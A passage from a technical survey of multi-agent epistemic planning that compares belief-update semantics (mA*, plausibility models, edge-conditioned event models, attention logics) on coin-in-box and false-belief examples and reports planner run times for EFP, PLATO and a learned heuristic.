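The second model adds a partial observer. This time A can see the lamp and B cannot. B knows that the coin lies tails up and that A wrongly believes it lies heads up. The lamp is on, so the actual world is again t·on. These are the links before the peek:

| From | A's links lead to | B's links lead to |
|---|---|---|
| t·on, actual | h·on | t·on, t·off |
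| t·off | h·off | t·on, t·off |
| h·on | h·on | h·on, h·off |
| h·off | h·off | h·on, h·off |

When A peeks while B watches, the repair gives A a link from t·on to itself, but it changes nothing at t·off, because t·off is not the actual world. After the update, B has links from (t·on, σ) to (t·on, σ) and (t·off, σ). At (t·on, σ), A believes the coin lies tails up. At (t·off, σ), A would need a link to (h·off, σ), which does not exist, so A has no links there and believes everything.

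B therefore considers it possible that A now believes contradictions. B is certain that A does if the lamp is off, although the lamp has nothing to do with the coin. Bel_A ⊥ is false at the actual world, so testing it only there does not reveal the problem, and the check has to cover every reachable world.

The repair can also change the beliefs of an oblivious agent. Suppose C knows that the coin lies tails up and that A believes it lies heads up, and C then looks away while A peeks. C's only link from t leads to t, so after the update C considers only (t, ε) possible. Nothing has happened in that world, so A should still believe "heads" there. But we changed A's link at t before the update, and the change carries over to (t, ε). C now believes that A correctly believes "tails", even though C noticed nothing. This contradicts the theorem, which says that oblivious agents keep their beliefs.

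We can avoid both effects by making the repair after the update. Wherever a full observer has no links from a pair containing σ or τ, we add a link from that pair to itself. In the second model, this also repairs A at (t·off, σ), and in C's case it leaves (t, ε) unchanged. It doesn't help with the lamp, because A still ends up considering only one world possible.

A single link to the actual world does not work for partial observers. If C wrongly believes that the box is closed and sees A peek into it, such a link would reveal to C how the coin lies, which a partial observer must not learn.

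### Ranking the possible worlds

All these problems arise because, when A is certain that the coin lies heads up, A's links contain no information about what A would believe if that were wrong. The logicians Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets, among others, add this information with a *plausibility ordering*, which ranks the worlds that an agent cannot tell apart. The agent believes whatever is true in the most plausible of them. The less plausible worlds stay in the model, and the agent uses them to form new beliefs if an observation rules out the more plausible ones.

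*Don't Plan for the Unexpected* (Andersen, Bolander and Jensen, 2013) uses such models for planning with a single agent. In one example, an agent shuffles a coin under a dice cup. The coin is biased, so she believes it has landed heads up, but she also considers tails possible. The event model for lifting the cup has two events, seeing heads and seeing tails, which she can tell apart.

In the new ranking, the pair (w, e) is at least as plausible as (v, e′) if and only if either e is more plausible than e′, or the two events are equally plausible and w is at least as plausible as v. The two ways of lifting the cup are equally plausible, so the old ranking of the worlds carries over. If the coin landed tails up, she can now tell that world apart from the heads world, so only tails is left and she believes the coin is tails up.

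We need all four combinations of coin and lamp, with the heads worlds ranked above the tails worlds. When A sees tails, t·on and t·off remain, so A is still unsure whether the lamp is on.

Giving each agent its own ranking also solves B's problem. No agent can distinguish the actual world from that same world, so at least one world always remains. This holds at both t·off and t·on, and B correctly concludes that A now believes the coin lies tails up.

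The event model for oblivious agents has to drop the one-way link from the peek to ε. In the new model, C cannot tell the two events apart but finds ε more plausible, so C still believes that nothing happened but can revise that belief later. If A opens the box without C noticing and then peeks into it in front of C, C can conclude that the box must be open.

The drawback is that the modeller must decide in advance what every agent would believe after every possible surprise. For example, if C finds the box open, the modeller must already have specified whether C would suspect A or B of opening it. Ordinary links don't require this decision. The model for human–robot teams in *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (2023) builds on Baltag and Smets's logic and also includes the agents' conditional beliefs from the start.

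Belardinelli and Zhang raise two further objections to plausibility models. The first is that these models make every agent right about its own beliefs, so they cannot represent an employer who sincerely professes to believe in gender equality but consistently favours one gender in hiring. The second is that no plausibility update can produce a certain kind of doubt. If Bob tells Alice only that her door *might* be open, she may stop believing that she locked it without coming to believe anything new about the facts.

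Their alternative works directly on Kripke models. If an agent believes φ and hears that φ might be false, the update adds worlds where φ is false to those the agent considers possible. If the agent doesn't believe φ, nothing changes. This weakens a belief, whereas a peek replaces a false belief with the opposite one. We could still use it as a first step, to make A unsure about the coin before applying the ordinary update for the peek.

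### Separate links for knowledge and belief

*Simultaneous Representation of Knowledge and Belief for Epistemic Planning with Belief Revision* (Buckingham, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2020) extends mA* by giving each agent an S5 accessibility relation for knowledge and a KD45 accessibility relation for belief. When new information contradicts an agent's beliefs, the agent's new belief worlds come from the knowledge relation. The method also allows false announcements, which mA* excludes.

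In the lamp example, A believes but does not *know* that the coin lies heads up, so A's knowledge links also lead to the tails worlds. If A falls back on all the tails worlds compatible with what A knows, A stays unsure about the lamp.

We can think of this as a plausibility ordering with only two ranks, one for the worlds that fit A's beliefs and one for the other worlds that fit A's knowledge. It needs less input from the modeller than a full ranking but contains less information. Suppose A believed but did not know that the lamp was on. If A falls back on every tails world, A loses this belief along with the one about the coin. A full ranking can preserve it by ranking t·on as more plausible than t·off.

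### Tracking each belief separately

Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin (2024), in *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision*, do without Kripke models when they compute the effects of actions. For each agent and each fluent p, they record whether the agent has a true belief about p and whether the agent has a "mere belief" about p, meaning a belief that is not knowledge. The two entries are independent, which gives four combinations. The first three occur in our story about the coin:

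| True belief | Mere belief | Attitude | In the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Observation | A is looking at the coin |
| Yes | Yes | Lucky belief | A has looked away, and the coin still lies heads up |
| No | Yes | False belief | B has turned the coin over |
| No | No | No belief | A has never seen the coin |

When A looks again, the entry for true belief becomes "yes" and the entry for mere belief becomes "no". The other entries, including A's entries for the lamp, do not change, so A learns nothing about the lamp.

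The same kinds of entry exist for beliefs about beliefs. If B observes A's entries, B notices when they change, but if C has a mere belief about them, C keeps that belief, which may become false. Engesser and colleagues use these entries to model variants of the Sally–Anne test from developmental psychology, in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room. In one variant, Sally looks through the window and corrects her belief about the marble, while Anne still thinks Sally is mistaken.

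Planning in this system is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as classical planning, which does not model agents' beliefs. Planning with unrestricted event models is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists.

The restrictions that make this possible are severe. The system cannot express that A believes "the coin lies tails up or the lamp is on" without having a view on either. Beliefs about beliefs stop at the second level, and agents never forget. Engesser and colleagues also point out that an agent who observes that another is not looking knows whether the other's belief is true, false or absent, so if B sees that A has looked away, B cannot be unsure what A thinks about the coin.

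They say that mA* does not account for belief revision. This is too strong, since the repair does revise full observers' beliefs about the sensed fluent. However, the cases it misses show why they wanted a different foundation.

### Standards for a good revision

Researchers on belief change distinguish *updating* beliefs because the world has changed from *revising* them because they may have been wrong. Anyone who sees B turn over the coin should update their beliefs, while A should revise its beliefs after peeking a second time. The planner in *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* (2018) has a separate operation for each and applies them to formulas describing the agents' beliefs instead of to a Kripke model.

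The usual standard for single-agent belief revision is a list of eight postulates that Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985. One of them, Success, requires the agent to believe the new information after the revision. Another, Consistency, requires the revised beliefs to be free of contradictions unless the new information is itself contradictory. Plain product update violates Consistency when A peeks.

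Thielscher and Son write that there is still no established theory of how to revise a Kripke model that represents several agents' beliefs. They adapt the eight postulates to the case where one agent learns something about the world, and prove that a simple method called full-meet revision satisfies all of them. The method also satisfies all but one of their postulates for repeated revisions.

These standards still allow a lot. The Inclusion postulate is meant to stop an agent from adding too much, by allowing only beliefs that follow from the old beliefs and the new information together. But when the two contradict each other, every statement follows from them, so Inclusion allows any belief, including A's unexplained belief about the lamp.

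Full-meet revision has the opposite problem. In its classical single-agent form, when new information contradicts an old belief, it discards all the old beliefs and keeps only what follows from the new information. A would see tails and correctly remain unsure about the lamp, but she would also forget that B was in the room.

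## When agents are wrong or unsure about who is watching

When A peeks, an mA* planner works out the frame of reference at the actual world and builds the event model from it. Everyone who notices the peek then agrees about who else noticed it. That makes sense only if they already agreed about who was in a position to notice. For each condition φ in the "observes" and "aware of" lines for the action, the following should therefore hold beforehand:

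CB_{F ∪ P} φ if φ is true at the actual world, and CB_{F ∪ P} ¬φ if it is false.

When B watches A peek and C misses it, the assumption requires A and B to commonly believe that B is looking at the box and that C is not. The assumption fails in the plan where A distracts C, opens the box and peeks, because B never notices the distraction.

### How B misjudges C

After the three steps, B considers h·op and t·op possible. In both worlds, nobody has distracted C, so C is looking at the box. But C's links from both lead to h and t, where the box is closed and A has not peeked. B therefore believes that A opened the box and looked inside while C was looking at it, but that C still thinks the box is closed and A has not peeked.

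The error begins when A opens the box. In the actual world C is looking away, so the planner makes C oblivious. The event model then links the opening to ε for C in *every* world, including those where C is looking.

*A New Semantics for Action Language mA∗* (Pham, Izmirlioglu and colleagues, 2023) describes the same error in a story without a distraction. Only A and B are looking at the box, but B starts out believing that C is looking too. When A opens the box, the standard update makes B believe that C still thinks it is closed.

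We avoided this problem earlier by adding a line that lets attentive onlookers notice a distraction. But that changes the story, and it doesn't help if B really did miss the distraction.

### Links with conditions

While modelling the Sally–Anne test in *Seeing is Believing*, Bolander (2014) found a way to handle cases where agents are wrong or unsure about who is watching. In the test, Anne moves Sally's marble from a basket to a box while Sally is away, and children have to say where Sally thinks it is. Children under four generally get it wrong.

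Bolander first represented Anne's move with an ordinary event model, in which Sally's only link from the move leads to "nothing happens". This gives the right answer, that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket. But it gives the same answer even if Sally stays in the room, because her absence is built into the graph.

Bolander solved this by putting a condition on each link. Sally has a link from the move to itself if she is in the room, and a link from the move to "nothing happens" if she is not. The same graph then works for both versions of the story. He called this an edge-conditioned event model.

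Formally, Q_i now contains triples (e, γ, e′), where γ is a formula. Such a triple means that agent i has a link from e to e′ in worlds where γ is true. Product update changes only in its second step:

R′_i = {((w, e), (v, e′)) : (w, v) ∈ R_i and, for some γ, (e, γ, e′) ∈ Q_i and (M, w) ⊨ γ}.

We test γ at w, the world where the link starts, so an agent can notice an event in one world and miss it in another.

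This matters most when somebody is wrong about who is watching. In a harder test that Bolander models, John puts a chocolate bar in a drawer and leaves the room. He then watches through the window, unnoticed, as Mary moves the chocolate to a box. The test is to say where Mary believes that John believes the chocolate is, and the right answer is the drawer.

Here the condition is "John sees Mary". It is true at the actual world, so John notices the move, but false at the only world Mary considers possible, where John misses the move and still believes that the chocolate is in the drawer. Buckingham and colleagues analyze a similar story in which Sally secretly watches Anne, and show that standard mA* gives the wrong result, because Anne ends up believing that Sally knows about the move.

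### Running the plan again

Pham and colleagues used conditional links to give mA* a new semantics. The language stays the same, so our four lines for peeking don't change. Let δ_i be the condition in agent i's "observes" line and θ_i the condition in its "aware of" line, and treat a missing line as a condition that is always false. The event model for sensing has the usual three events, with these links for agent i:

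| Link | Condition |
|---|---|
| From σ to σ, and from τ to τ | δ_i ∨ θ_i |
| Between σ and τ, both ways | ¬δ_i ∧ θ_i |
| From σ to ε, and from τ to ε | ¬δ_i ∧ ¬θ_i |
| From ε to ε | ⊤ |

For A's peek, δ_A is always true, θ_B is "B is looking", and θ_C is "C is looking". The models for world-altering actions again have only σ and ε.

We can now rerun A's plan. The distraction gives the same four worlds as before, since no agent's role in it depends on the state. At h·d, C is looking away when A opens the box, so C's links from the actual world lead to worlds where the box is closed. At h and t, which B considers possible, C is looking, so C's links from the worlds that the opening produces there lead to h·o and t·o, where the box is open.

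The peek works in the same way. C is looking away in the actual world and misses it, but at h·o and t·o C is looking and becomes a partial observer. The final model again has twelve worlds, seven of them reachable from h·dop, and these are the links:

| From | A's links lead to | B's links lead to | C's links lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| h·dop, actual | h·dop | h·op, t·op | h·d, t·d |
| h·op | h·op | h·op, t·op | **h·op, t·op** |
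| t·op | t·op | h·op, t·op | **h·op, t·op** |
| h·d | h·d, t·d | h, t | h·d, t·d |
| t·d | h·d, t·d | h, t | h·d, t·d |
| h | h, t | h, t | h, t |
| t | h, t | h, t | h, t |

Only the two entries in bold have changed. In the standard update, both were "h, t". These are the effects on what everyone believes at h·dop:

| Formula | Standard update | Conditional links |
|---|---|---|
| Kw_A tail | True | True |
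| Bel_B Kw_A tail | True | True |
| Bel_C ¬Kw_A tail | True | True |
| Bel_B looking(C) | True | True |
| Bel_B Bel_C opened | False | True |
| Bel_B Bel_C Kw_A tail | False | True |
| Bel_A Bel_B Bel_C Kw_A tail | False | True |

A's three goals are true either way, so testing only those goals would not reveal the difference. But B now believes that C saw A look, while C saw nothing, and A knows that B is wrong. The difference would matter if A's plan depended on B keeping quiet about the peek in front of C, because B now thinks that C already knows about it.

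Conditional links also work if B is unsure whether C is looking. B then considers some worlds possible where C is looking and others where C is not. After A peeks at the coin, C believes that A knows how it lies in the worlds where C was looking, but not in the others. B is therefore unsure whether C knows that A has looked.

### One graph for every audience

The event model no longer depends on the state, so a planner can build it once for each action and reuse it for every audience.

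Conditional links save space, but they do not let us represent anything that ordinary event models cannot. Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl (2025) prove this in *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)* by splitting each event according to which of its conditions are true. In our plan, B is looking in every world, but C is looking only in some. We can therefore split σ into "A sees tails while C is looking" and "A sees tails while C is not looking", and do the same for τ. With ε, this makes five events.

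Buckingham and colleagues repair mA* by building such a graph directly. They work out the frame of reference separately at each world and create a copy of σ and τ for each frame that occurs. Each copy's preconditions allow it to happen only in worlds with that frame. For our plan, this gives the five events we just described, and the updated model is the same as with conditional links.

The split version can become very large. Belardinelli and colleagues consider an event that reveals one fact to n agents, each of whom may or may not be paying attention. Their conditional graph grows in proportion to n, but they prove that any ordinary event model with the same effect needs at least 2^n events. Each possible group of attentive agents needs its own event because the links from the real event differ from group to group.

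### What the observers can still count on

Our theorem about what each class believes after sensing no longer holds in full. Oblivious agents still keep their old beliefs. Each full observer still learns the sensed fluent f, if we again leave aside false beliefs about f itself, but f may no longer be common belief among the full observers.

Buckingham and colleagues give an example in which someone phones A to tell her that a certain fact is true. A believes that B cannot hear the call, but B has hacked her phone and is listening. Both are full observers and learn the fact, but A believes that B does not know it. In the original mA*, the fact would have become common belief between them.

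What an observer believes about another agent now depends on the class in which it *believes* that agent to be:

- If B notices the peek and believes that A is a full observer, B will believe that A knows how the coin lies.
- If B believes that C is oblivious, B's beliefs about C's beliefs about the coin and the box stay as they were.

B's own class still depends on the actual world. B cannot become a full observer by mistakenly believing that it is one.

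When the common belief condition at the start of this section holds, each agent has the same beliefs after the standard update as after the one with conditional links. If we start at the actual world paired with the real event and follow the links of A and any other observers, every world we reach has the same frame of reference, so each link's condition has the same value in all of them. An oblivious agent's link leads to ε, where the two graphs have the same links.

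A modeller can therefore test the condition before each action and use the simpler method where it holds. One benefit of that method, our limit on the number of reachable worlds, relied on observers agreeing about who noticed what, so it does not carry over to plans where they disagree.

### Did Anne read the letter?

So far, every agent has been certain whether the action took place, even if some were wrong. In *Reasoning about Non-Deterministic Observability and Hypothetical Action Occurrences in Multi-Agent Domains*, Pham, Son and Pontelli (2023) look at agents who are unsure, using a well-known story from a textbook by van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Kooi.

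Two stockbrokers, Anne and Bill, are sitting in a Wall Street bar when a messenger brings Anne a letter. The letter says whether a company called United Agents is doing well, which neither of them knows yet. Bill goes to order a drink. By the time he comes back, Anne may have read the letter.

Suppose that the company is in fact doing well. Let g be the world where it is and b the world where it is not, with links for both agents between all of them. The event model again has three events:

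| Event | What happens | Precondition | Anne's links | Bill's links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ | Anne reads that the company is doing well | The company is doing well | σ | σ, τ, ε |
| τ | Anne reads that it is not | The company is not doing well | τ | σ, τ, ε |
| ε | Anne does not read the letter | ⊤ | ε | σ, τ, ε |

Two worlds and three events give six pairs. We lose (b, σ) and (g, τ), in which the letter would be wrong, and four worlds remain:

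| World | Has Anne read the letter? | Anne's links lead to | Bill's links lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (g, σ) | Yes | (g, σ) | All four |
| (b, τ) | Yes | (b, τ) | All four |
| (g, ε) | No | (g, ε), (b, ε) | All four |
| (b, ε) | No | (g, ε), (b, ε) | All four |

If Anne read the letter, the actual world is (g, σ), and she knows that the company is doing well. Bill is unsure whether she knows, because he considers some worlds possible where she does and others where she doesn't.

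**If she left it unread,** the actual world is (g, ε), and she doesn't know how the company is doing. Bill has the same links as in the first version, so he has the same beliefs.

In both versions, Anne knows that Bill is unsure. The whole model is S5, and nobody has a false belief. *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi, 2026) uses the second version, with Bob in place of Bill, to introduce a formal proof system for what agents know after an event. The system requires links to run both ways, so it can handle the letter example but not a peek that C fails to notice.

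### Suspicion compared with the other classes

The letter lets us compare Bill's suspicion with partial observation and obliviousness. Let "well" mean that the company is doing well, and suppose that Anne does read the letter:

| Bill | Links from σ lead to | Bel_Bill Kw_Anne well | Bel_Bill ¬Kw_Anne well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the table and watches her read (partial observer) | σ, τ | True | False |
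| Goes to the bar and wonders (suspicious) | σ, τ, ε | False | False |
| Never thinks that she might read it (oblivious) | ε | False | True |

A partial observer gains a belief about Anne, while an oblivious agent keeps a belief about her that has become false. A suspicious agent, such as Bill, loses a belief. Before he went to the bar, he believed that Anne did not know how the company was doing, but afterwards he has no belief about whether she knows.

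Bill loses this belief even if Anne never touches the letter and the belief is still true. Pham, Son and Pontelli emphasise that he cannot return to what he believed before he left the table. A planner therefore cannot always treat "Anne does not read the letter" as an empty step. It has to perform an update with ε as the real event, because Anne's just having the opportunity to read the letter has changed what Bill believes.

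A suspicious agent can also learn the truth more easily later. Suppose Anne truthfully tells Bill, "I know how the company is doing", without saying how. If Bill was suspicious, he rules out (g, ε) and (b, ε), which leaves (g, σ) and (b, τ), and he now believes just what he would have believed if he had watched her read. If Bill was oblivious, he considered only (g, ε) and (b, ε) possible. Her statement is false in both, so the ordinary update leaves him with no links.

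The other agents may or may not notice the suspicion. In the story of the dirty children, when C only pretends to be asleep, A and B are sure that she is asleep. Baltag and colleagues also describe a case where C wakes up to what looks like the middle of a conversation, and she and the other two stare at each other. A and B have already spoken, and they can see that C suspects it.

This case needs 14 worlds, seven in which A and B talked and seven in which they did not. C also has to allow for different conversations. She knows that if she and A were both clean, B would have worked out that B was dirty and would have said so. Bill's suspicion is simpler because he knows which question Anne would have learned the answer to, but not the answer.

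### "May observe" and "may be aware of"

To describe suspicion in mA*, Pham, Son and Pontelli add two kinds of statement. "May observe" applies to an agent who is unsure whether the action happens but would be a full observer if it did. "May be aware of" applies to one who would be a partial observer. In the notation we have been using, the letter story becomes:

```
read⟨x⟩ determines well
x observes read⟨x⟩
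y aware of read⟨x⟩ if at_table(y)
y may be aware of read⟨x⟩ if ¬at_table(y)
```

At most one of the four kinds of statement may apply to an agent at a time. The agent's links then depend on which one it is:

| Statement that applies | Links from σ | Links from τ | Links from ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observes | σ | τ | ε |
| Aware of | σ, τ | σ, τ | ε |
| May observe | σ, ε | τ, ε | σ, τ, ε |
| May be aware of | σ, τ, ε | σ, τ, ε | σ, τ, ε |
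| None | ε | ε | ε |

Because these links are conditional, agents can also be wrong about who is suspicious. We can therefore model the child who pretends to be asleep by making "C is asleep" a fluent and making C suspicious when it is false. A and B believe that C is asleep, so they also believe that C is oblivious.

The same graph covers both versions of the letter story. The designated events are σ and τ if Anne reads the letter, and only ε if she doesn't. Pham, Son and Pontelli assume that the modeller knows whether she read it, and they leave the case where the modeller is also unsure for future work.

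The statements can also be used twice in a row. Suppose Anne reads the letter while Bill is at the bar, and Bill then reads it while she is in the bathroom. Each of the four worlds splits into one where Bill has read the letter and one where he hasn't, which makes eight. Both know that the company is doing well, but neither knows whether the other knows.

The published definition contains a slip. For sensing actions, it gives an agent links from ε to σ and τ only if the conditions for "may observe" and "may be aware of" are both true, which the language does not allow. Under a literal reading, Bill would suspect nothing if Anne left the letter alone. The worked example shows that either condition should be enough, and the table above uses that reading.

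"May observe" has a deeper problem when the action is a sensing action. Suppose Anne may have read the letter aloud, and Bill thinks he may have heard good news over the noise of the bar. If she did read it, he considers (g, σ), (g, ε) and (b, ε) possible, so he believes that she has not read bad news. But at (g, ε) he also has a link to (b, τ), where she has read bad news, so he does not believe that he believes this.

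This violates condition 4, which requires agents to be aware of their own beliefs. Bill cannot tell good news from no news, or bad news from no news, yet he can tell good news from bad. One fix would be to split ε into two events, one where Bill imagines hearing good news and one where he imagines hearing bad news. "May be aware of" does not have this problem, and neither does "may observe" for world-altering actions, which have only two events.

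### Attention as a fact about the world

The fluent "looking(C)" is true when C is paying attention, and agents can have beliefs about it as they can about the coin. Early versions of this idea, including one by Bolander and colleagues from 2016, used a single fact for each agent to record whether that agent was paying attention to everything or to nothing. Bolander's work on false-belief tests instead used a separate fact for each pair of agents, such as "John sees Mary", so that John can watch Mary without her watching him.

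Bolander also specified that when agents start or stop watching someone, both they and anyone watching them notice the change. Under this rule, B would notice A distracting C if B were watching C.

Belardinelli and Bolander took the next step in *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents* (2023), where an agent can attend to some facts and ignore others. A single event may reveal several facts at once, always truthfully. Two principles determine what each agent makes of it:

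- *Attentiveness.* An agent who attends to a revealed fact learns it, and learns that she was attending to it.
- *Inertia.* An agent who does not attend to a fact believes that the event did not reveal it.

An agent can therefore be a full observer of one part of an event and oblivious to another. In mA*, by contrast, each agent has only one observer class for the whole action. If A's peek revealed both which side of the coin faces up and whether the coin is gold, mA* could not represent A noticing the side but missing the metal.

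Belardinelli and colleagues illustrate this with Ann, who is reviewing a job applicant's CV. The CV shows that the applicant has published in top journals and contributed to diversity. Ann believes she will pay attention to everything, but she attends only to the research record. Afterwards she knows about the publications but has no view on whether the applicant has contributed to diversity. Because she still believes she paid attention to everything, she thinks the CV did not mention any such contributions. An AI agent that has read the whole CV does not know what Ann attended to, so it cannot tell which parts she has learned.

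Ordinary event models need 25 events to represent this story of two agents and two facts, while models with conditional links need four, one for each combination of facts that the event might reveal.

Belardinelli and colleagues also put a second condition on each link, which must be true at the world where the link ends. This condition lets an agent learn about her own attention. Suppose C is unsure whether she has a clear view of the box, and then sees A peek. If we test the condition only at the start of the link, C still considers it possible that she has no clear view. Testing it at the end as well rules out the worlds where she has none. As before, this can leave an agent with no links, for example if C was certain she had no clear view and then sees the peek.

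In their 2025 logic, agents can attend to any formula. Each agent has a set of formulas at each world, and "a attends to φ" is true at a world if φ is in a's set there. The formula can be about beliefs, so an agent can listen to what B says about the coin while ignoring C. It can also be about attention, so an agent can attend to what others are attending to.

The basic logic does not require these sets to be coherent, so an agent may attend to "φ and ψ" without attending to "ψ and φ". The modeller therefore adds principles that suit the scenario. Under one such principle, an agent attends to a conjunction exactly when they attend to both of its parts. This fits an agent who can divide their attention between two facts, but not one who can take in only one fact at a time. Under another, *attention introspection*, agents are always right about what they attend to. A model with this principle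 could not represent Ann's mistake about her own attention.

The 2023 logic has no counterpart to our partial observers. In that logic, when an event reveals a fact, an agent either learns the fact or believes that the event did not reveal it. B does neither when A peeks, so describing B still requires the links from σ to both σ and τ that mA* gives to partial observers.

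## Finding plans that use sensing actions

So far we have taken A's plan as given and worked out its effects. A planner has to find such a plan. Briglia and colleagues define the planner's input as the fluents, the agents, the actions, and formulas for the initial beliefs and the goal. A solution is a sequence of actions that turns the initial model into one where the goal is true.

The coin problem has eight fluents, three agents and 21 actions. Each agent can open the box, peek or shout, which makes nine actions, and each can distract or signal to either of the others, which makes twelve more. A's goal is

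Kw_A tail ∧ Bel_B Kw_A tail ∧ Bel_C ¬Kw_A tail.

### Forward search

The most direct method starts from the initial model and tries out actions until the goal is true:

1. Take the next model from a queue, which at first contains only the initial model.
2. For every action that is possible there, work out the frame of reference and compute the updated model.
3. Merge bisimilar worlds, and discard the result if the search has already produced an equivalent model.
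4. If the goal is true in the new model, return the actions that led to it. Otherwise add the model to the queue.

The search is breadth-first. It tries shorter plans before longer ones, so the first plan it finds is a shortest one.

Suppose everyone starts out looking at the closed box, A has the key, and attentive onlookers notice a distraction. Only seven of the 21 actions are possible at first. A can open the box, and each agent can distract either of the others. These actions lead to only four different models, because the resulting beliefs are the same no matter who distracts a given agent.

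The shortest plans that reach the goal have three steps, and there are four of them. In each, either A or B distracts C, before or after A opens the box, and then A peeks. The planner may return any of the four, including one in which B distracts C. If B might not help, the modeller has to leave B's actions out of the problem.

The planner may also have information that the agents lack. Baral and colleagues count a plan as successful only if it works from every possible initial state, but many planners take a model with a single actual world as input. Suppose the coin lies tails up and the goal is for B to believe this. Such a planner will accept the plan in which A opens the box, peeks and shouts "tails". A could not have known in advance that this plan would work, because A could not have truthfully shouted "tails" if the coin had been heads up.

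Marking both t and h as designated worlds removes this advantage. The plan then fails because the shout is impossible at h. A needs a branching plan, in which the next step depends on what A sees, rather than a plain sequence of actions. A's original goal doesn't require a branch, because the same three steps achieve it whichever side is up.

### From Kripke models to possibilities

*EFP and PG-EFP* (Le, Fabiano and colleagues, 2018) presents two planners that search forward in this way. EFP searches breadth-first, while PG-EFP first tries models that look closer to the goal. In both, the modeller states who observes each action and the planner derives everyone's new beliefs.

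Their successor, EFP 2.0, can also replace Kripke models with *possibilities*. A possibility u gives every fluent a truth value and every agent a set of possibilities, namely those that the agent considers possible in u. Before anyone peeks, the coin story has two possibilities, t and h, which differ on which side is up and satisfy

t(i) = h(i) = {t, h} for every agent i.

The definition is circular, since t belongs to a set that is part of t. Ordinary set theory forbids this, so possibilities are defined in a version that allows sets to contain themselves. In that version, bisimilar worlds automatically correspond to the same possibility.

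Now let the coin lie heads up, and let A peek while B watches and C is distracted. The peek adds two possibilities, h′ and t′:

| Possibility | For A | For B | For C |
|---|---|---|---|
| h′, actual | {h′} | {h′, t′} | {h, t} |
| t′ | {t′} | {h′, t′} | {h, t} |

These are the beliefs we found earlier with product update. C's beliefs point back to the old h and t, so the planner can reuse them without making a copy for C.

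### A planner written as logical rules

PLATO, the planner that Burigana and colleagues presented in 2020, also uses possibilities, but it is written as a set of logical rules. A general-purpose solver looks for a set of facts that satisfies all the rules, and these facts include the plan. This method is called answer set programming, and Pontelli and colleagues had also used it for the coin story.

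The three classes of observer appear directly in the rules. When an agent senses something, PLATO makes a new copy of a possibility in three cases:

- It is the actual one.
- A chain of full observers' links leads to it from the actual one, and it agrees with the result of the sensing action.
- A chain leads to it that starts with a partial observer's link and contains no oblivious agent's link.

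A partial observer keeps all links between the copies of the possibilities, while a full observer keeps only those between copies that agree on the sensed fluent. An oblivious agent's links lead from the copies back to the old possibilities.

If A peeks while neither B nor C is looking, only h meets one of these conditions, so PLATO creates only h′. Product update would also create the world where A sees tails, which no agent considers possible.

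To build the initial state, PLATO creates one possibility for each combination of truth values of the fluents that are not common belief, then removes those that contradict the description. It links every remaining pair for every agent. If an agent is supposed to know whether a formula holds, PLATO deletes that agent's links between possibilities in which the formula has different truth values. In the coin story, only the coin's position is unknown, so PLATO creates two possibilities and deletes no links.

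The solver looks for a plan of one step, then two, and so on, reusing its work from each failed attempt. In a benchmark where three agents search a corridor of rooms for boxes and tell each other what they find, PLATO took 14 seconds to find a three-step plan. A version that did not reuse earlier work took 154 seconds and found no four-step plan within the 25-minute limit.

Burigana and colleagues wrote PLATO partly because such rules are easier to verify than an ordinary program. They prove that the planner evaluates formulas, builds the initial state and updates beliefs as the possibility-based version of mA* requires.

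### Run times for the coin in the box

Burigana and colleagues ran PLATO and EFP 2.0 on five versions of the coin problem, each with three agents, eight fluents and 21 actions. The versions differ in how many steps the shortest plan needs. All times are in seconds, on a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory:

| Shortest plan | EFP 2.0, Kripke models | EFP 2.0, possibilities | PLATO | PLATO, checking for repeated states |
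|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 3 steps | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 5 steps | 1.44 | 0.37 | 1.21 | 4.21 |
| 6 steps | 14.62 | 2.93 | 6.69 | 31.82 |
| 7 steps | 38.26 | 6.00 | 16.18 | 278.80 |

On the longest plan, EFP 2.0 is about six times as fast with possibilities as with Kripke structures. PLATO becomes faster than the Kripke version at five steps but is always slower than the possibilities version. Checking whether a state is equivalent to an earlier one, a normal part of forward search, makes PLATO 17 times slower at seven steps. The check has to be written as rules, and the solver spends much of its time expanding them.

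A seven-step plan is short, but 21 actions can form about 1.8 billion sequences of that length. Checking preconditions and merging equivalent models rules out nearly all of them.

PLATO does much worse with more agents. In the Selective Communication benchmark, agents move between rooms, and only those in the speaker's room or an adjacent one hear an announcement. With nine agents and a ten-step plan, PLATO took 839 seconds with one solver setting and timed out with another, whereas EFP 2.0 with possibilities took 1.78 seconds.

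### Learning which models are close to the goal

A heuristic estimates how far a model is from the goal, so the planner can try promising models first. H-EFP, a later version of EFP, has four hand-designed heuristics. The simplest counts how many parts of the goal are already true. The other three use a planning graph, which gives a rough estimate of how soon each formula could become true.

Briglia and colleagues instead trained a graph neural network, in which each node of a graph repeatedly combines information from its neighbours. Kripke models suit this type of network well because they are already graphs with labelled links.

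The planner deep creates training examples by exploring small problems and recording how many steps separate each epistemic model from the nearest goal. A neural network learns to predict this number from the model and a graph of the goal formula. During planning, deep expands the model with the lowest sum of the predicted distance and the steps already taken.

For the coin problem, they trained the network on the instances with three-step and six-step plans and then compared it with breadth-first search. "Models" is the number that each search expanded:

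| Shortest plan | Breadth-first: models | Breadth-first: seconds | Network: models | Network: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 2 | 0.008 | 2 | 0.084 |
| 3 steps (training) | 11 | 0.022 | 17 | 0.139 |
| 5 steps | 102 | 0.118 | 75 | 0.279 |
| 6 steps (training) | 912 | 1.057 | 359 | 1.425 |
| 7 steps | 2,523 | 3.214 | 1,721 | 7.102 |

Both methods found a shortest plan every time. At seven steps, the network expanded about a third fewer models than breadth-first search but took more than twice as long, because it spent about 4.1 milliseconds on each model, compared with 1.3 for breadth-first search. At that rate, it would have to expand less than a third as many models as breadth-first search to be as fast. Briglia and colleagues attribute much of the time per model to evaluating the models one at a time instead of in batches.

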